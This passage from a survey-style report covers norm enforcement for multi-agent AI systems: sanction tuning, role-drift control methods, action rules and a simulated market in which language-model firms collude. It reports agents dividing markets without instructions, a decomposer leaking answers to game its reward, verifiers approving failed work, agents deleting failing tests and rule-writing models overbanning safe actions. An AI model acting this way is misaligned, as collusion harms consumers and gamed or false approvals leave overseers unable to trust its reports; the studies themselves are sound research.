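| Naive sensitivity | How far each violation rate must change if the other stays fixed | 1.4 | 36.6 | 52.3 |
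| n-CPT sensitivity | How far both violation rates must change together | 1.4 | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| Random search | None | 1.6 | 50.4 | 63.3 |

The n-CPT method was the most reliable when good settings were rare. In the experiment with four good settings, it never needed more than 13 revisions, while the worst runs of the other strategies took between 104 and 216. However, it requires the most computation, and Naive synergy was often slightly faster when good settings were common.

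The advantage of n-CPT over random search is smaller than Dell'Anna and colleagues report. They write that random search would explore 98.8% of the settings on average in the hardest experiment. But 98.8% is the share of settings that miss the target, so random search would explore that many only in the worst case. If *k* of *n* settings are good, a random search that starts at a random setting and never repeats one needs (*n* − *k*)/(*k* + 1) revisions on average. With three good settings among 256, that is about 63 revisions, or a quarter of the settings. n-CPT is still about five times faster in that experiment. With 96 good settings, however, no strategy saves even one revision on average, and in two of the easier experiments n-CPT was slightly slower than random search would be.

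The 2019 experiment has a similar problem. Its two informed strategies needed 9.85 revisions on average, compared with 92.39 for three uninformed searches, but those searches mostly explored near the current setting. In the scenario with 73 good settings, they took about 9, 15 and 174 steps, while random search would need about 2.5. This is partly because the step counts include returns to earlier settings.

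### Changing the rule itself

When the rule is at fault, rewriting it is a better remedy than tolerating violations. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this without estimating the agents' preferences. They treat each agent as a black box and use only interaction traces, which in their experiments are records of vehicles' journeys along a 10-kilometre highway. A separate evaluator labels each journey good or bad. In the experiments, a good journey kept carbon dioxide emissions below 100 grams per second and took less than 450 seconds.

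Comparing these labels with the norm gives four cases:

| | Driver obeyed the norm | Driver broke the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Good journey | The norm fits | The norm forbids harmless driving |
| Bad journey | The norm permits harmful driving | The norm fits, but the driver disobeyed |

Only the bottom right cell justifies stronger enforcement. If most bad journeys are in the bottom left cell, a higher fine will not help, because those drivers are already complying.

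The program generates new versions of the norm from the recorded journeys, for example by lowering the limit or applying it only to trucks, and keeps the version that matches the most labels. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 1,500 journeys each, starting from randomly chosen speed limits that a quarter of drivers ignored. When the program could both loosen and tighten a norm, the average share of journeys that the norm classified correctly rose from 54% to 78%.

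The starting norms were easy to beat, though, because about 52% of the journeys were good and a norm that forbade nothing would have scored almost as well as they did. On new journeys simulated with no norm in force, scores rose only from 50% to 59%, which suggests that the revised norms partly fitted peculiarities of the original records. These scores also describe journeys already made. Drivers may behave differently once the new norm applies, so an operator would have to monitor it too.

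### Agents that decide on sanctions

On the ring road, one central component observes all the drivers, fines them and revises the fines. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), Yan, Nardin and colleagues argue that central control becomes impractical in large distributed systems. They present NPL(s), a programming language in which agents can judge one another and decide how to respond. It extends an older normative language by separating sanction rules from the norms that trigger them, so several norms can share a sanction and a sanction can depend on circumstances.

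In one example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to complete a task. If Alice misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule calls for a fine of 20. A second norm multiplies the fine by a surcharge of 10 and gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to collect the 200. If Bob fails, another rule calls for Bob's removal from the system.

The language only determines which sanctions are due, and an agent or the environment has to carry them out. Yan and colleagues assume that the environment removes Bob automatically. The chain of enforcers therefore ends in an automatic penalty, as Grossi and colleagues showed it must.

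Yan and colleagues apply the language to a laboratory plant that fills yogurt bottles. One agent runs a filling station and checks the work of a valve agent, which estimates how fast the liquid flows. If bottles contain too much or too little, the station agent lowers its rating of the valve agent. Once the rating falls below a threshold, the station agent tells the valve agent to correct its estimate, and after three violations in a row it orders the valve to clean itself. The plant agent supervises the station similarly. After five violations in a row, it can stop sending orders to the station or ask a person to repair the station.

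Each agent responds through its own plans, so two station agents could treat the same violation differently, but the designers wrote the available sanctions and their conditions in advance. The underlying model also has a component that checks whether past sanctions worked and another that revises norms and sanctions. The case study omits both, though together they could do locally much of what the ring road's loop does centrally. Yan and colleagues do not measure whether the sanctions improve filling, and they leave tests in the real plant to future work.

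The two systems need different kinds of observation and authority. The ring road's monitor must see every car and make no mistakes, and its operator must have the power to fine every driver. In the yogurt plant, a station agent needs to observe only its own bottles, but the valve agent has to accept its orders, which the case study assumes it always does. Local judges also lack the records to tell whether a norm serves the whole plant, and a judge with its own interests may be unfair, like the dishonest host in the simulated town. It seems sensible to have agents handle individual violations while a central component compares results and revises the rules.

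### Agents without stable preferences

The ring road's drivers have fixed preferences, and a high enough fine deters all of them. It isn't safe to assume either of language-model agents. On the ring road, adding a fine could never give drivers a new reason to break a norm, but in the purchasing experiment, Gemini 3 Flash became less compliant once the prompt mentioned a small, unlikely fine. A search designed for the ring road's drivers would respond to such a drop by trying only higher fines. It might find one large enough to restore compliance, but it would never test removing the fine. There may be no fine high enough to deter Anchor, the agent that kept committing crimes in the simulated town.

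The parts of the loop that use only observed behaviour could still carry over. An operator can record whether agents comply and whether the work succeeds, change a sanction, and compare the results. When estimates of preferences are inaccurate, Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest treating the expected violations as a prediction to refine over time rather than a firm upper limit. When preferences change, they suggest giving old records less weight and using a network that tracks change.

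Without reliable predictions, though, the system has to try more sanctions on live agents, and some of those trials will make matters worse. Even when preferences were fixed and correctly estimated, the n-CPT method needed 162 revisions in its slowest run. A new prompt or a model update could change how agents respond long before a search that long ends.

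## Checking each message against the sender's role

Tuning fines takes many trials, and some agents ignore fines. Rewriting an agent's message before anyone reads it avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on penalties. AMELI also placed a checker between sender and recipient, but that checker could only accept or reject messages in a fixed format. Agent Trajectory Control (*ATC*; Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) is designed for agents that write ordinary prose. It scores how far each draft message strays from the sender's role, has a language model rewrite it, and only then adds it to the conversation that the whole team reads.

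Maliha and colleagues score role drift turn by turn, so a single message that does another role's job counts as drift. To follow an agent over a run, they add up its scores, giving older turns slightly less weight. A drifting message may still be true and useful. In one of their examples, a retriever, whose job is to find documents, reports that a contract probably needs the finance lead's approval, "so the answer is yes". Nobody has checked that answer, but the retriever's teammates may treat the question as settled. Maliha and colleagues expect drift to worsen in long conversations, because the shared text keeps growing while the role prompt stays the same, and agents start to imitate what they read.

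### Four signs of drift

Before the run, the designer gives each role a description, some example messages, a list of permitted speech acts and a contract. A speech act is what a message does, such as asserting, asking, verifying or delegating. The contract lists the role's required and prohibited behaviours.

An encoder, a small model that turns text into numbers, converts the draft and its context into a vector *z*. Messages that do similar things should point in similar directions. From the role's description and examples, ATC builds a set of typical directions, 16 per role in the experiments, and all mixtures of these directions make up the role's space. Let *P* be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector inside the sender's space, and let *Q* do the same for the space of all the other roles combined. The score then has four terms:

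- Deviation, *D*out = ‖*z* − *Pz*‖², is the squared length of the part of the message outside the sender's role.
- Leakage, *D*leak = ‖*Qz*‖², is the squared length of the part inside the other roles' space.
- The speech-act term, *D*ling, comes from a classifier that gives each speech act a confidence between 0 and 1. It adds up the confidences for acts that the role may not perform.
- The contract term, *D*logic, is the number of prohibited behaviours in the message plus the number of required behaviours missing from it.

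The total, which Maliha and colleagues call role-drift energy, is

*E* = α*D*out + β*D*leak + γ*D*ling + δ*D*logic,

with weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75 in their experiments. In a pilot, they sorted messages from two benchmarks with a fixed rubric. Messages that fitted their role scored 0.36 on average, and drifting ones scored 1.47. Deviation and leakage were strongly correlated (0.76), which they read as a sign that drifting agents move towards a colleague's role and not just away from their own. Some of that correlation may be geometric, though. The vectors have a fixed length, so a message with less of its length in one space has more left over for the others.

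### A verifier that starts planning

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions. The verifier's role is the direction *u* = (1, 0) and the planner's is (1, 1)/√2, so the roles overlap. The verifier drafts a message telling the executor what to do next, and the encoder maps it to *z* = (0.6, 0.8).

The part outside the verifier's role is (0, 0.8), so deviation is 0.8² = 0.64. The part along the planner's direction has length (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 ≈ 0.99, so leakage is 0.98. If the classifier is 90% confident that the message delegates work, which the verifier may not do, and the message also breaks one prohibition in the contract, the total is

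*E* = 0.64 + 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.82.

ATC then looks for a target *ẑ* inside the verifier's own space that makes

‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² + λ‖*Qẑ*‖²

as small as possible. The first part keeps the target close to the original message. The second discourages whatever the verifier's role shares with other roles, and λ sets how strongly. When a role has a single direction *u*, the solution is *ẑ* = *cu*, with

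*c* = (*u* · *z*) / (1 + λ‖*Qu*‖²).

Here *u* · *z* is 0.6 and ‖*Qu*‖² is 0.5, so with λ = 0.5 the coefficient is 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 and the target is (0.48, 0). With λ = 0 it would be (0.6, 0). λ only shortens the vector here, but in a role with several directions it also changes the relative sizes of their coefficients. If one direction is fully shared with the other roles and a second, at right angles to it, is not shared at all, λ = 0.5 divides the first coefficient by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

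In the example, a message at exactly (1, 0) is perfect verifier behaviour and has no deviation, but its leakage is still 0.5 because the roles overlap. *Q* covers all the other roles together, so adding a role to the team can raise this baseline but never lower it.

### From a target to a new sentence

The target is a list of numbers, so ATC uses a language model to write the revised message. The model receives the draft, the target, the role, the contract, the permitted speech acts and the conversation, and produces a new version. With an open model, the designer could shift the model's internal state towards the target. For models that accept only text, Maliha and colleagues describe the step simply as role-constrained revision.

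In the examples, the retriever's rewritten message no longer draws a conclusion. An executor that was about to mark a request as approved in shared memory now says it must wait for the memory-writer and the verifier. A memory-writer that drafted "The user should choose option B because it is cheaper" instead records that option B has the lowest cost. This last rewrite loses very little, since any teammate can draw the conclusion.

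The mathematics guarantees only that the target does at least as well as plain projection on the quantity that ATC minimises. This guarantee doesn't cover the new text, so ATC encodes and scores the message again. However, the published algorithm sends the rewritten message regardless of the second score, even if the message still drifts. ATC is therefore weaker than the gate at the train station, which never let a forbidden state occur.

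### Results in teams of ten and twelve

Maliha and colleagues tested three teams. One had ten agents on the same model, another had ten agents from five model families, and the third had twelve agents from at least five families, including a policy auditor and a domain specialist. The teams worked on three benchmarks. EntCollabBench simulates office workflows with permissions and approvals, MultiAgentBench covers a range of group tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs. All methods had the same role prompts, tools and limits, and each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

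The table gives the results for the twelve-agent team on the enterprise benchmark. A machine judge decided whether each message was consistent with its sender's role.

| Method | What it changes | Task success | Role consistency | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Agent | One agent replaces the team | 55.1% | 65.8% | not given | not given |
| Prompt-Only | Nothing beyond role prompts | 59.2% | 67.4% | 12.4 | 24.3 |
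| Struct-Role | A role label on every message | 62.9% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 24.8 |
| CAA | Shifts the model's internal state | 64.1% | 74.8% | 12.8 | 27.1 |
| A-MEM | A linked memory | 65.7% | 72.1% | 15.8 | 31.2 |
| SEA | Edits the model's internal state | 66.3% | 76.6% | 13.1 | 29.3 |
| SOP-Role | A fixed order of communication | 66.8% | 78.2% | 13.6 | 28.5 |
| ATC | Scores and rewrites messages | 76.4% | 93.5% | 15.2 | 32.4 |

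ATC beat the best alternative on this benchmark by 6.5 points in the single-model team, 8.3 in the mixed team of ten and 9.6 in the team of twelve. On the software bugs, its lead grew from 5.4 to 7.8 points. Runs in the largest team were a third longer with ATC than with prompts alone.

Removing any part of the score lowered success. Removing the deviation term lowered it the most, to 68.2%, and removing the speech-act term lowered it the least, to 72.1%. Success also varied with the strength of the leakage penalty, λ, from 71.3% at λ = 0 to a peak of 76.4% at λ = 0.5, then down to 73.6% at λ = 2.

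In the stress tests, the researchers asked an agent to do a colleague's job, sent a correct result through an agent with no authority to act on it, or revised an earlier decision late in the run. ATC succeeded in 68% to 72% of these cases, about 13 percentage points more than the fixed order of communication. With prompts alone, the success rate was 40% to 44%.

### How much of this is role control?

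Average drift energy was also lower with ATC, at 0.11 compared with 0.29 for the best baseline. This is weak evidence, since ATC uses drift energy to find and correct drift. Role consistency is a more independent measure, but Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge may be biased. Automated judges can be reliable on this kind of question. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 100 outputs by hand without seeing the labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 96% to 100% of the outputs, depending on the role. That check covered a different judging task, so it makes ATC's consistency scores more plausible but does not confirm them.

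Task success is the best evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a role. But ATC gives every message a second draft and the other methods don't, and a second draft may improve a message for reasons unrelated to roles. When Maliha and colleagues rewrote only messages with a drift energy above 0.50, about a quarter of them, success was 71.3%. Rewriting the rest as well added 5.1 points, even though those messages scored much closer to the pilot's average for stable messages than to its average for drifting ones. A useful control would be to rewrite every message with a plain request to improve it.

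Without the rewriting step, success was 69.7%, ten percentage points higher than with prompts alone. The source of this gain is unclear, because for agents that accept only text, rewriting is the only step that changes what teammates read.

The figures for model calls and tokens are also hard to interpret. If each rewrite takes a model call, rewriting every message should roughly double the number of calls, but the number rose by only 23%. With output capped at 512 tokens (word fragments) per turn, 12.4 calls could generate at most about 6,300 tokens, yet the reported average for prompts alone is 116,000. The researchers must be counting calls or tokens differently. If the call counts do correspond to messages, each of the twelve agents spoke about once per run, so the runs were much shorter than the long conversations that motivated ATC.

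Even a perfect role check would let errors through, because a message can fit its sender's role and still be wrong. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with verifiers, using teams in which a planner reads the full requirements, an executor edits the files, and a verifier gives the final verdict. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that had failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time. Some just repeated the executor's claim to have finished. Approving work is part of a verifier's role, so ATC would be unlikely to flag these approvals unless the contract required evidence and the checker could tell whether the evidence was real.

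### When drifting helps

Agents sometimes help by stepping outside their role. A retriever may notice that the plan rests on an outdated document and say so, but a strict controller might rewrite the warning into a neutral list of search results. Maliha and colleagues audited 100 messages in which roles legitimately overlapped, and found that 5.6% of the corrections were harmful with λ = 0.5 and 18.4% with λ = 2. Even at the lower rate, a run with twelve such messages would have about a 50% chance of at least one harmful correction, if the errors were independent.

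The largest measured benefit from drift comes from training rather than run-time behaviour. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a question-answering system in which a decomposer splits a question into parts for a much weaker solver, and rewarded only correct final answers. The decomposer learned to put the answer into its sub-questions, so the solver had only to copy it. Accuracy reached 55.0%, compared with 29.7% when a training penalty held the decomposer to its role. On average, the penalty removed 86% of the improvement from training.

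Cao and colleagues argue for holding the decomposer to its role even when accuracy alone would favour letting it drift, because the division of labour has other purposes, such as letting cheap solvers work in parallel and letting people audit each step. In their second system, a reader was supposed to answer from retrieved documents but learned to rely on memory. This looked harmless only because the documents and the reader's memory usually agreed. When they altered the documents so that the correct answer changed, this reader was right 59% of the time, compared with 87% for a reader held to its role.

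Whether to enforce a role depends on why the designer created it. A verifier meant to provide an independent check should not rewrite the code and then approve its own work. If a role exists only to spread the workload, there is less reason to enforce it. Enforcement can also make agents follow their roles too closely. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which an agent puts its role's objective ahead of the team's task.

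Stricter enforcement does not reliably improve results either. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles existed only in prompts with teams whose tool permissions enforced them, and found no significant difference in how often they passed. Enforcement cut the verifiers' attempts to edit code from 256 to 72, but cases of the executor doing the planning rose from 261 to 416. *Global Coherence* offers a possible reason for the uneven value of roles, which seem to matter most when agents hold different information. In its reanalysis of earlier TeamBench runs (2026), the full team's pass rate was 13.4 points higher than that of a single agent that lacked the requirements, but the difference between the team and a single agent that had them was small and not statistically significant.

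The GPT-4o judge used by Yang and colleagues counts an agent as overstepping only if it does another role's work itself. The agent may still comment on that work or suggest what a colleague should do. This is one way to preserve useful help. An ATC contract could similarly let every agent report a problem but reserve the decision for the responsible role.

### Steering an agent while it writes

ATC acts on a finished draft, while Dynamic Role Activation Steering (DRAS), a method from Yang and colleagues, intervenes as the model generates the text. DRAS changes the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

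To find the direction in which to push, they run the model on the same subtasks with and without the role instruction and average the difference in activations at one layer. This gives a steering vector *v*. They also train a simple detector on activations from outputs that kept to the role and outputs that overstepped it. At each step of generation, the detector estimates the probability *p* of overstepping, and DRAS replaces the activation *h* with

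*h* + α*pv*,

where α sets the overall strength. With α = 1.2, their setting for one model, a probability of 0.9 adds 1.08 times the steering vector, while a probability of 0.05 adds only 0.06 times. An agent that is keeping to its role is therefore left almost undisturbed. When Yang and colleagues applied a constant push instead, overstepping fell slightly further, but the model sometimes produced meaningless text.

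The tests of DRAS covered 1,200 software tasks and used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one system, ChatDev, steering reduced the share of tasks in which Qwen agents overstepped their roles from 42.7% to 7.8%. Average completion time fell from 341 to 211 seconds because agents wasted less effort on each other's jobs. A method that judged each finished response and regenerated the bad ones reduced overstepping to 15.3% of tasks but took 461 seconds. ATC also regenerates finished messages, so it probably adds some of the same delay.

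In one case, a code reviewer listed the problems in a program and then began writing a corrected version. The detector's estimate rose before any code appeared. With steering, the reviewer described the changes and left the programmer to make them.

The reported gain in software quality, from 0.755 to 0.838 in the same system, is less convincing than the drop in overstepping. The quality score combines the absence of placeholder code, whether the program runs, and how closely its text matches the request, so a program can score well and still do the wrong thing. DRAS requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Larger models may need DRAS less, since they overstepped less often in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Even so, overstepping still occurred in 35.8% of tasks at 14 billion parameters.

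### Rules about actions

For many dangerous violations, the command that follows a message matters more than the message's wording. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) enforces rules on the actions an agent is about to take. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

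In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so this result doesn't show how well the rules would work against unfamiliar hazards. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, which is negligible in runs of ten seconds or more. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules instead, it turned a vague requirement about spills into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant.

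Blocking an action does not have to lower task success if the agent can try another. When an agent generates a forbidden action, Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, goes back and samples a permitted one. In retail and airline customer service, it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task utility from 61.0% to 64.3%.

AgentSpec can check an action precisely, because the agent has to declare it in a form that software can recognise. It cannot check a memory-writer's recommendation of option B, because the recommendation involves no tool call. ATC can catch the recommendation, but its score depends on an encoder and a classifier that may misread the message. A team could use ATC to control messages between agents and AgentSpec to control their actions.

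### Constraints that weaken along the way

ATC and AgentSpec both compare behaviour with rules written in advance, outside the conversation. But many rules exist only in a user's request, and agents have to pass them on. This can lead to what Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call constraint drift, where a safety constraint is present at the start but no longer governs the action that matters.

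An agent can lose a restriction when it summarises its memory. A coding agent told not to delete files outside the login module might summarise a long conversation and keep only "clean up irrelevant files". Permissions can also widen during delegation. An agent with permission to inspect a configuration file might hand the task to another agent, which takes it as permission to edit the file. Li and colleagues also describe private data leaking through internal messages, logs that don't record why an action was allowed, and agents that weaken a constraint to finish a task, for instance by deleting a failing test.

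They propose storing each safety-critical constraint as a signed record with a version number, scope and expiry date. Before an agent takes a critical action, the system checks the action against the current record rather than the agent's memory of it, and checks that the agent's delegated authority covers the action. They concede that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" is hard to turn into such a check, and they would leave some cases to human review.

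One test of part of this idea used 4,979 recorded traces from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in teams of agents. Filtering only the final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 27.2% of traces to 2.9%, but 68.8% of traces still leaked private data through internal messages or shared memory. Checking every transfer reduced these internal leaks to 4.6%. Because the test only removed forbidden content from recorded conversations, it could not show whether agents would rephrase a secret or perform worse without the missing information.

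The replay did not test delegation, where a role check seems most likely to fail. A planner may assign a task without mentioning the user's prohibition. An executor may then carry out the task and a verifier may approve it, with all three acting within their roles.

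## A simulated market with public rules and escalating fines

Some violations do not show up in any single message or action. Two companies can limit competition through how much each chooses to produce, without communicating, and a checker that looked at their decisions one at a time would find nothing wrong. To address this problem, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had language models run competing firms in a simulated market in the Institutional AI experiment of January 2026. A separate system searched market data from many rounds for signs of collusion and fined the firms responsible.

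### Two firms and two products

The market follows a model that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Firms choose quantities, and the market sets the price, which falls as total output rises. In the experiment, two firms can each make products A and B, up to 100 units a round in total. The price of each product is

*P* = 100 − *Q*/2,

where *Q* is the number of units the two firms make between them. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs.

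If each firm maximises its own profit given the other firm's output, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other product. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither firm can gain by changing its own output alone, and it serves as the benchmark for competitive behaviour.

The firms can do better by dividing the market. If firm 1 makes only A and firm 2 makes only B, each produces 60 units at a price of $70 and earns $1,800. Firm 1 could cheat by adding 20 units of B, which would earn it another $200 that round and cost firm 2 $600. But firm 2 could retaliate by entering the market for A, so the division can last if both firms care enough about future rounds.

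Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that language models arrive at this arrangement without instructions to collude. Their agents could not communicate, aimed to maximise long-run profit, and did not know that the game would end after 50 rounds. They kept notes on their plans and insights between rounds. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each firm took over one product completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level. Firms did not return to a product they had left, although returning would have been profitable in the short run.

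### One round under a published rulebook

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues copied this market and added an enforcement system. The system's rules are in a manifest, a machine-readable file that it issues before the first round. The manifest contains a governance graph, which lists the states a firm can be in, such as "active" or "fined", and the permitted transitions between them. The manifest also sets the size of the fines, how long each penalty lasts and what a firm must do to recover. Two programs apply these rules: the Oracle monitors the market with fixed formulas and no language model, and the Controller imposes the sanctions.

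The designers write each norm in ABDICO, a version of a grammar for rules that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced in 1995. The central norm against collusion looks like this:

| Part of the grammar | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute: who the norm applies to | Any firm |
| Deontic: must, may or must not | Must |
| Aim: the required conduct | Choose independently |
| Object: what the conduct concerns | The quantities it produces |
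| Condition: when the norm comes into play | The Oracle finds evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else: the consequence | The firm moves from active to warning |

The condition does not quite match the aim. The norm requires firms to choose independently, but the Oracle can observe only quantities and the resulting market shares. A firm that independently decided to give up its expensive product could meet the condition just as a colluding firm would.

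Suppose firm 1 has made only A for several rounds and firm 2 only B. The next round goes as follows:

1. Each firm receives a notice of its current status, studies the market history and chooses its quantities.
2. The Oracle checks the public data for four signals: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, firms' outputs staying unusually close together, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. The last two are above their limits, so the Oracle opens a case containing the evidence and the identifier of the rule.
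3. A decision procedure in the manifest looks up the firm's state and requests the transition from active to warning.
4. The Controller confirms that the manifest contains this transition, that the firm is in the right state and that any waiting period is over. It then applies the transition.
5. The log records the case, the rule, the old and new states, and the time at which the change takes effect.
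6. The market sets the prices and pays out profits, and the next notice shows the firm's new status.

The firms can still divide the market, but the Controller cannot invent a fine or move a firm straight from active to suspended. The system therefore controls the firms through sanctions and the Controller through regimentation. Regimentation would also have restrained the dishonest host in the simulated town, who upheld its own false reports, but only if someone could verify that the host was running the published rules.

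The log helps with that verification. It is append-only and records the requests the Controller refused as well as those it granted. Each entry includes a digest of the manifest, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would change if anyone altered a rule. An auditor can use the digest to find out which rules were in force and then replay each decision. The digest does not reveal whether someone has deleted a log entry. An auditor could detect deletions if each entry also included a digest of the previous entry, or if the firms kept their own copies of the log.

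In a companion theory paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain why they place enforcement outside the agents. They argue that a capable model may pass its tests and still treat its instructions as optional when they conflict with its goal. They therefore recommend that designers look for an environment in which obeying is the agent's best option, whatever its internal goals.

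### Moving up and down the ladder

The sanctions form a ladder of four states, and the manifest includes a way back from each penalty.

| State | Consequence | Way back to active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | A public notice, but no fine | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | A clean record, or a compliance credit |
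| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm earns a credit after the market structure has recovered in two consecutive rounds. It can hold up to three credits, which lose value over time. Spending one lowers the firm's fine by one level and can move the firm into a short "credited" state before it returns to active. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues included these ways to reduce punishment because a firm that expects to be punished whatever it does has more reason to hide its collusion than to stop.

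Under the deterrence condition, higher fines can deter firms even when imposed less often. Perfect division raises each firm's profit by $356 a round. The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which removes the incentive only if the firm expects to pay it in more than half of all rounds. The highest fine is the full $1,800, which removes the incentive if the firm expects to pay it in one round in five.

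Fines were not always that frequent. In round 25 of one run with GPT-5 Mini, firm 2 faced the top rate and had paid $3,028 in total, but it had last been fined in round 11. Its notice still showed no clean rounds. A single fine in 14 rounds is too rare to make division unprofitable, even at the top rate.

### Ninety runs under each regime

The experiment compared three regimes. Without governance, the agents had only the goal of maximising long-run profit. Under the "constitutional" regime, the prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that decisions might be monitored, but violations carried no penalty. (The name does not refer to Anthropic's training method.) Under the "institutional" regime, the Oracle and Controller enforced the manifest.

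Three of the six model configurations paired a model with itself, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other three paired two different models from these three. Each configuration had 15 runs under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

The researchers measured collusion in two ways. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if the two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output. With two products, it is the difference between the two quantities divided by their total, so it runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a single product. At the competitive benchmark, concentration is 0.54 and specialisation is 0.27, because each firm already favours its cheaper product. The collusion tier depends on how far each measure exceeds its benchmark:

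| Tier | Specialisation above benchmark | Concentration above benchmark | Or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | Not above | Not above | |
| 1, mild | Any smaller excess | Any smaller excess | |
| 2, moderate | More than 25% | More than 15% | |
| 3, strong | More than 75% | More than 50% | More than 50% and 30% |
| 4, severe | More than 150% | More than 80% | More than 100% and 50% |

Each of tiers 2 to 4 applies when a run exceeds either of its limits. The last column gives lower limits, with specialisation listed first, that count only when a run exceeds both.

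| Result | No governance | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean excess specialisation (the more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Mean excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Mean total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

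Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, to between 1.53 and 2.07. Treating each configuration as one observation gives a *p*-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six observations. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. With 15 runs in each group, some of that variation may be due to chance.

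The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs. On average, the first sanction took effect at about round five. There were only 12 suspensions because the Controller refused another 244 requests in which the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24 of them. Since suspensions and credits were so rare, the warnings, fines and notices must account for most of the change.

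### Fines or notices?

Firms under enforcement received a notice every round, whether or not they had to pay a fine. It listed the patterns the system monitored, both firms' statuses and any penalties. It also gave advice on how to recover, beginning with "Diversify across commodities". The written prohibition contained no such advice and no feedback on the firm's conduct. Specialisation is one of the two outcome measures, so an agent that followed the advice would have lowered its tier even if the fines had no influence on it.

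No published comparison separates these effects. While choosing the final settings, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the prominence of the fines, the timing and number of credits, and how long a firm stayed at a given fine level. They do not report the results, and none of the variations they describe removed the notices. The most useful additional regimes would remove either the deductions or the notices and keep the other the same.

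A related experiment suggests that deductions from profits can lower prices even when they are not explained. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, studied two price-setting sellers, both running on DeepSeek-V3.1. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the sellers reached 0.57 with a prompt that encouraged them to protect their profits. A prompt warning that the market was being monitored lowered this to 0.24. Silent deductions, which grew when high prices persisted, lowered it to 0.08. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had recognised a penalty. Each group had only seven runs, so the difference between the effects of the warning and the deductions is uncertain.

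Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, obtained nearly the opposite result outside a market. Pairs of agents had become used to approving each other's work without the evidence the rules required. Cahyono then deducted 10 points for each such approval, as much as an agent could earn for a correct verdict. In pairs running on GPT-6-Luna, both agents still approved in 66% of episodes, compared with 83% without the penalty, and the drop was not consistent across pairs. When the same penalty came with an audit message that named the violation, the figure fell to 19%. The message made much less difference with the other two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, where both agents still approved in 82% and 86% of episodes.

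A penalty sometimes works without an explanation, though adding one sometimes makes a weak penalty much more effective. The penalty and the explanation probably both contributed in the Cournot market. Cahyono's agents had formed their habit before the penalties began, whereas the Cournot firms faced enforcement from the start. Fines may therefore have a weaker effect if an operator introduces them after firms have divided a market.

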